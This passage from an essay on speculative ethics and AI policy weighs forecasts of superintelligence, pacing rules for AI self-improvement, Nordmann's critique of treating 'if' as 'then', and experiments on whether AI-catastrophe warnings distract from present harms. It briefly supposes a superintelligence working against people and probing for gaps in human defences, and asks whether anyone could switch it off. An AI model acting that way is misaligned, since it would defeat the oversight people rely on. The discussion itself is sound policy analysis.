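One possible trigger is AI's ability to do open-ended research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) plan to test this repeatedly. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. A government could decide now what it will do the first time reviewers accept such a paper. But companies might keep their best systems out of the test, and an AI could become dangerous without being able to write a good paper.

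Trigger-based plans also give politicians an excuse to avoid hard choices. Lempert and colleagues warn that people sometimes pretend to be adaptable so they can leave a hard choice to somebody else. Announcing a trigger with no money, law or staff behind it is probably an example.

### Four proposals and the predictions behind them

Several writers have based recommendations on structural predictions about advanced AI. These recommendations differ in how much harm they would do if the predictions were wrong.

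Bostrom and colleagues assumed that superintelligence may arrive this century, and the directions of change they looked for depend on that assumption. They compare these directions to a vector field, which has an arrow at every point, like a wind map. A socialist and a libertarian start from different points, but both might have reason to care more than they do now about preventing a reckless race between developers.

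Some of the policy directions conflict. People now alive might want superintelligence soon, because it could cure them of ageing, but they would also want developers to take time over safety. Better cooperation between countries will be useful even if superintelligence does not arrive. But Bostrom and colleagues also mention preferring a path that gives one actor a decisive advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world in an emergency. If no such emergency came, people would have accepted a dangerous concentration of power without getting the benefit it was meant to provide.

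In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue more specifically that AI systems doing research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. At that speed, a law that took five years to pass would come after fifty years' worth of change. They therefore want people to start working now on problems such as extreme concentrations of power, the treatment of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space.

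MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that superintelligent advisers could solve some of these problems better than we can, but argue that other decisions will come too early to leave to them. If progress turns out to be slow, early work on space law will have been premature but will have taken little effort, and safeguards against tyranny will be useful anyway. Binding rules would be a more serious mistake, because people would have written them before anyone understood the machines.

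Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicts that AI could soon improve AI too quickly for people to keep it safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt to development as neither feasible nor desirable. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators who work inside the companies. The laws would also control the overall pace of development and limit how fast AI can improve itself. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that this limit would be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait.

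How much a fixed wait slows development depends on how fast AI is improving. If a company needs a year to build each new model, a 60-day wait makes the cycle about a sixth longer. If AI has reduced the cycle to one month, the same wait makes it three times as long. So the rule would slow development only a little if Amodei's prediction were wrong and a great deal if it were right, which is what we should want from a precaution.

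The 90-day limit would help much less if companies improved their systems continuously, because there might be no clear "new model" from which to count the days. It would also fail if evaluators could not find the dangers within 90 days, or if developers in other countries ignored the limit and caught up. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, but China's agreement to this is far from certain.

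Kapoor and colleagues expect people and organisations to set the pace of AI's effects. They also expect highly capable AI to remain widely available, so they don't think governments can rely on making every system safe or keeping dangerous users from getting access. They regard resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the most neglected defence. For example, a hospital that can keep treating patients when its computers fail is safer from cyberattacks, whether criminals or AI systems launch them.

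If AI's effects arrive faster than expected, many of these defences will be unfinished. Those already in place would still help against criminals with powerful AI, and the hospital would benefit from its backup system even if AI made no further progress. The defences would help least against a superintelligence working against people, because it could look for whatever the defenders had missed. A government that relied on resilience alone would therefore be betting that nobody will build such a system before there is a way to control it.

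## The objection that speculation misleads and wastes attention

Writing scenarios and drafting laws for machines that do not exist takes time from other work. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) argued that much of that time is wasted. He was writing about nanotechnology and "human enhancement", the idea that technology might give people endless lives or far greater mental powers, but his objection applies equally well to a singularity. He argued that people reason badly from possible futures, neglect present problems while they do so, and ask some questions that may not make sense. Someone could accept any one of these arguments and reject the other two.

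### How an "if" turns into a "then"

Nordmann noticed that writers who begin a sentence with "if" often treat the condition as settled by the end, so that "an imagined future overwhelms the present". He called this foreshortening the conditional.

His clearest example is immortality. It is reasonable to say that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that research will conquer ageing is already an accomplice to murder, and everyone has a duty to support the research, however unlikely it is to succeed.

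Suppose a writer gives a cure for ageing by 2050 a 2 per cent chance, and thinks a cure would be 90 per cent likely to cause a bitter dispute over who gets it. The chance of a cure followed by a dispute is 0.02 × 0.9, or 1.8 per cent. Both of the writer's estimates may be sensible, but someone who has read twenty pages about the dispute and one line about the cure could easily make the mistake of planning as though the dispute itself had a 90 per cent chance.

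Nordmann found the same slide in calls for privacy laws against machines that read thoughts. He also found it in calls to reorganise the economy for the abundance that molecular manufacturing might bring within 20 to 50 years, though nobody has yet achieved such manufacturing.

A forecast that extends a trend can also rest on an assumption that is easy to miss. According to the 2006 draft minutes of a workshop on links between brains and computers, patients could send a computer 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, up from 2 bits in 2002. At a similar rate of progress, according to the minutes, communication might be as fast as natural speech by 2020. But "similar rate" could mean two things, and neither gives 2020 as the date. If patients gained the same number of bits every year, they would manage about 22 letters a minute by 2020, or perhaps four words. If their speed kept multiplying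 by 20 every four years, they would match someone speaking 150 words a minute by about 2013.

Nordmann doubted that any existing trend led to speech-like communication of thought. In 2023 two American research teams reported implants that turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, around half the speed of ordinary conversation. The forecast he criticised was therefore not absurd, although its date was too early. He was still right that nobody was close to reading thoughts in general, since the implants pick up the brain's signals for moving the mouth and throat.

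He contrasted this with the warning that, if present global warming trends continue, the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades. (The date is much too early, but his point was about how people used such warnings.) People responded by asking whether the trend was real and whether anyone could stop it, rather than by working out an ethics of underwater life. They could answer both questions by studying the present and the past. The warning also did not assume any scientific breakthrough.

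The contrast is useful, although some people do now plan for life after the flood. A treaty that Australia and Tuvalu signed in 2023 lets some Tuvaluans settle in Australia each year, and provides that Tuvalu will remain a state despite rising seas. The negotiators could sensibly discuss the consequences of rising seas because scientists had already spent decades studying whether the seas would rise.

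Nordmann's weakest example is about AI. Bostrom had written in 2006 that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption that could well be false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann accused him of moving from "we can't be sure" to "both are equally likely", and called the prospect incredible. The accusation has some basis, since Bostrom did say that assuming AI was impossible or thousands of years away was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. But he asked people only to consider the possibility, and twenty years later it no longer looks incredible. The evidence for a forecast's condition is therefore a better test of the forecast than how strange it sounds.

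### What people might have thought about instead

Nordmann's second argument is that ethical concern is scarce and people waste it on incredible futures. He gave the example of deep-brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes to relieve tremors or severe depression. The electrodes can also change a patient's mood. Ethicists gave too little attention to these devices, which were already sending signals into patients' brains, while they debated machines that might one day read thoughts.

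The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that speculation is a red herring and that the real issue is setting the right priorities. King, Whitaker and Jones reconstruct her main argument in *Speculative Ethics*. Some possible futures would be very good or very bad, so people should think about them ethically to work out which to pursue and which to avoid. If ethicists waited for each problem to arise, scientists would have to choose their direction without moral guidance.

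King and colleagues object that this does not tell anyone which of the countless possible futures to think about. Roache had pointed out that rescuers will search a cave for a lost child even when they will probably fail. King and colleagues imagine several children lost in different caves, with too few rescuers to search every cave at once, and conclude that the rescuers should start where they have the best chance. That is right if each cave holds one child, but it can be wrong if some caves hold more. Suppose the rescuers have a 50 per cent chance of saving one child from the first cave and a 5 per cent chance of saving a party of fifty from the second. On average, they would save 0.5 people by searching the first cave and 2.5 by searching the second, so they should start with the second.

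Roache also used the example of bacteria that no antibiotic can kill, a future problem that clearly deserves attention now. King and colleagues answer that resistant bacteria were already killing patients, so doctors who cared only about present problems would have worked on resistance anyway. That is a fair reply about antibiotics, but some future dangers won't hurt anyone early enough to serve as a warning.

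The two sides are not far apart, since Roache accepts that some possibilities are too unlikely to be worth considering, and King and colleagues accept that some unlikely ones deserve attention. King and colleagues start by giving more weight to present problems, which seems reasonable when nobody knows much about future ones.

Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, restated the argument in terms of what people give up by spending their time on speculation. In a book on nanotechnology, the editors had suggested that raising an irrelevant worry is better than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip replied that this ignores the other worries people could have addressed. For example, devices that let hospitals monitor patients at home were likely to change how doctors and patients deal with each other, but few ethicists had written about them.

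This version of the objection is stronger because it doesn't depend on the imagined future being implausible. Even a fairly likely future can deserve less attention than a present problem. This version also treats the issue as one of priorities, as Roache does, which leaves the factual question of what people would have done with the time they spent on speculation.

Ethicists might not have used their attention well even if they had avoided speculation. King and colleagues report that ethicists writing about stem cells concentrated on the moral status of embryos and neglected informed consent, the exploitation of women and the ownership of cell lines. The embryo debate crowded out other subjects even though it was not speculative, since researchers were already destroying embryos.

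Speculation can also be worth the attention it takes even when the forecast behind it fails. The Human Genome Project spent 5 per cent of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions. In 1999 Francis Collins, a leader of the project, described how a doctor in 2010 might use a patient's genes to choose preventive drugs, but medicine had not reached that point by 2010. King and colleagues still think the early work on ethical, legal and social questions was useful, because it helped people write guidelines and laws in advance, including on how employers and insurers may use genetic information.

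Roache's reply therefore answers the argument from scarcity well, but it does not stop people from treating a speculative "if" as established fact. Someone who treats a 2 per cent chance as a certainty will set the wrong priorities, however carefully she has thought about her values.

### Questions about beings unlike us

Nordmann's third argument is that people cannot intelligibly imagine themselves as something other than they are. He asks whether the world would be better with many more people like Martin Luther King or Mahatma Gandhi. He sees no standpoint from which to judge, and wonders whether these people would start hitting one another. Enthusiasts avoid the difficulty by treating a person as a product with separate features that an engineer could improve. They can then imagine stronger, quicker and longer-lived people without asking what a good life would be for them.

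In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, Hansson draws on the philosophers W. V. Quine and Ludwig Wittgenstein to give a related reason for doubt. People developed their concepts for situations they meet, and those concepts may not settle questions about other situations. If a machine destroyed a married woman and made two perfect copies of her, there may be no fact for further thought to discover about which copy is her husband's wife, because nobody has ever needed the words "same person" to cover such a case.

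This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to say what would be good for minds very different from ours, but much less so for questions about what would happen to people as they are now. Many of the most urgent questions about superintelligence are of the latter kind, such as whether we would survive and whether anyone could switch it off. These questions are hard to answer, but their meaning is clear.

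### Examining the assumptions

Neither Roache's reply nor Nordmann and Rip's restatement deals with this third argument. Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, partly deals with it in a proposal he made in 2010 and developed in a later book. He thinks speculation has a place in thinking about technology, provided people examine what kind of knowledge supports it. He calls such work explorative philosophy rather than applied ethics, the branch of ethics that deals with practical decisions.

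The implant that reads thoughts, for example, would require better sensors, which engineers are steadily improving, a theory of how brains represent meaning, where progress is much slower, and a way to cope with the brain's tendency to reorganise itself around an implant. Listing these conditions separately directly counters the slide, because the reader can see how many conditions the "if" contains and which have little support. It also helps people ration their attention, since some visions depend on several things that nobody knows how to do.

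Grunwald's approach helps with the third argument because, even if people cannot judge a transformed life, they can ask what the vision of it reveals about their present wishes and fears. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, describe research of this sort on artificial placentas, which cannot yet replace pregnancy. Imagining how doctors or courts might press women to use one draws attention to a fault in care today, the habit of treating a pregnant woman and her fetus as opponents.

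Grunwald goes too far if he means that speculation can never justify practical advice. An opinion piece published by the Oxford Martin School similarly argues that idealized technologies can teach us only about theory. That is good advice against writing detailed rules for an imaginary machine. But a government can have good reason to take a cheap precaution even when it knows little about the danger, as the example of the £2 billion retraining system showed.

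Nordmann suggested that a vision deserves scrutiny if it underwrites research that someone is now funding. The leaders of several AI companies say they are trying to build superintelligence, and investors are paying for the attempt. By Nordmann's own standard, then, the leaders' claims about it deserve scrutiny now.

### Do warnings about AI distract people?

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* discusses this demand at length. The editorial's complaint depends on the testable claim that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs.

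Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this objection in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how great their impact would be.

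These are the effects of reading about catastrophe, compared with reading nothing:

| Rating | Scale | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | +0.36* (May) | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | −0.42* (May) | +0.11* |

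*\* Not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses.*

The headlines made people take catastrophe more seriously but did not consistently make them take immediate harms less seriously. The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 in May, which was just short of statistical significance and did not recur in the larger June experiment. The published figures for June imply a 95 per cent range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in May is unlikely, but a small one remains possible. In June, participants in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophe.

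This is good evidence about what people say just after reading a few headlines. It is weaker evidence about whether the two dangers compete for limited time and attention, because a participant can rate both nine out of ten but can't spend the same evening campaigning against both. Months of alarming news might also have effects that five headlines do not. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes claims only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

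The experiments provide even less evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Suppose a foundation with £10 million for work on AI moves £3 million of it from present harms to preventing catastrophe. Groups working on present harms lose that money even if the trustees are as worried about those harms as before. But if warnings of catastrophe persuade the trustees to raise the budget to £15 million, both kinds of work could gain. A survey of the public cannot show whether the foundation moved money or raised its budget.

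Government action in 2023 gives mixed evidence on whether the warnings drew attention away from other problems. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as threats to national security. Britain's AI Safety Summit, a few days later, concentrated on the dangers of the most advanced systems. Nobody knows what either would have contained without the warnings. Comparing budgets before and after would not settle the matter, because the release of ChatGPT changed so much at once. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then caused the worry about extinction, whereas critics suppose that the worry increased the investment.

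Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Several of these researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise campaigners, so they have a professional stake in the conclusion. If they are right, someone who wants the public to act on a distant danger has a practical reason to talk about nearer ones too.

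### Writing a conditional without the slide

The sentence "AI will soon make human judges obsolete, so Parliament must decide now what rights people will have in machine courts" states its condition as a fact. To repair it, the writer should restore the "if" and say how likely she thinks the condition is, by what date, and why. She can give a range if she can't defend a single figure. She should also add anything else that has to happen first, such as a government allowing machines to pass judgment, and change "rights people will have" to "rights people would have".

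She also needs more than a mere possibility. Hansson calls reasoning a "mere possibility argument" if it rejects an action only because it could lead to something bad, or recommends one only because it could lead to something good. Such an argument is sometimes enough. If a visitor to a weapons factory puts a new pistol to his head as a joke, "it may be loaded" is a good reason to stop him, since pistols often are loaded and he loses nothing by putting it down. "This vaccine may cause autism" is a bad reason to refuse the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, since researchers have found no difference in autism between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and nobody has described a plausible way for the vaccine to cause it. The same kind of argument could also recommend the vaccine, on the grounds that it may prevent autism.

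Finally, she should look for something people can check today, as climate scientists did, and ask whether her proposal is worth the time it would take from other work. The repaired version might read: "I think there is a 10 to 40 per cent chance that AI systems will decide cases more accurately than judges by 2040. If they do, and Parliament lets them decide cases, people would need a way to appeal against their decisions. Courts can test today's systems on old cases whose outcomes are known to be wrong. The tests would occupy a few officials for a year and also teach us something about human judges. Parliament can wait for the results before it passes a law on machine courts."
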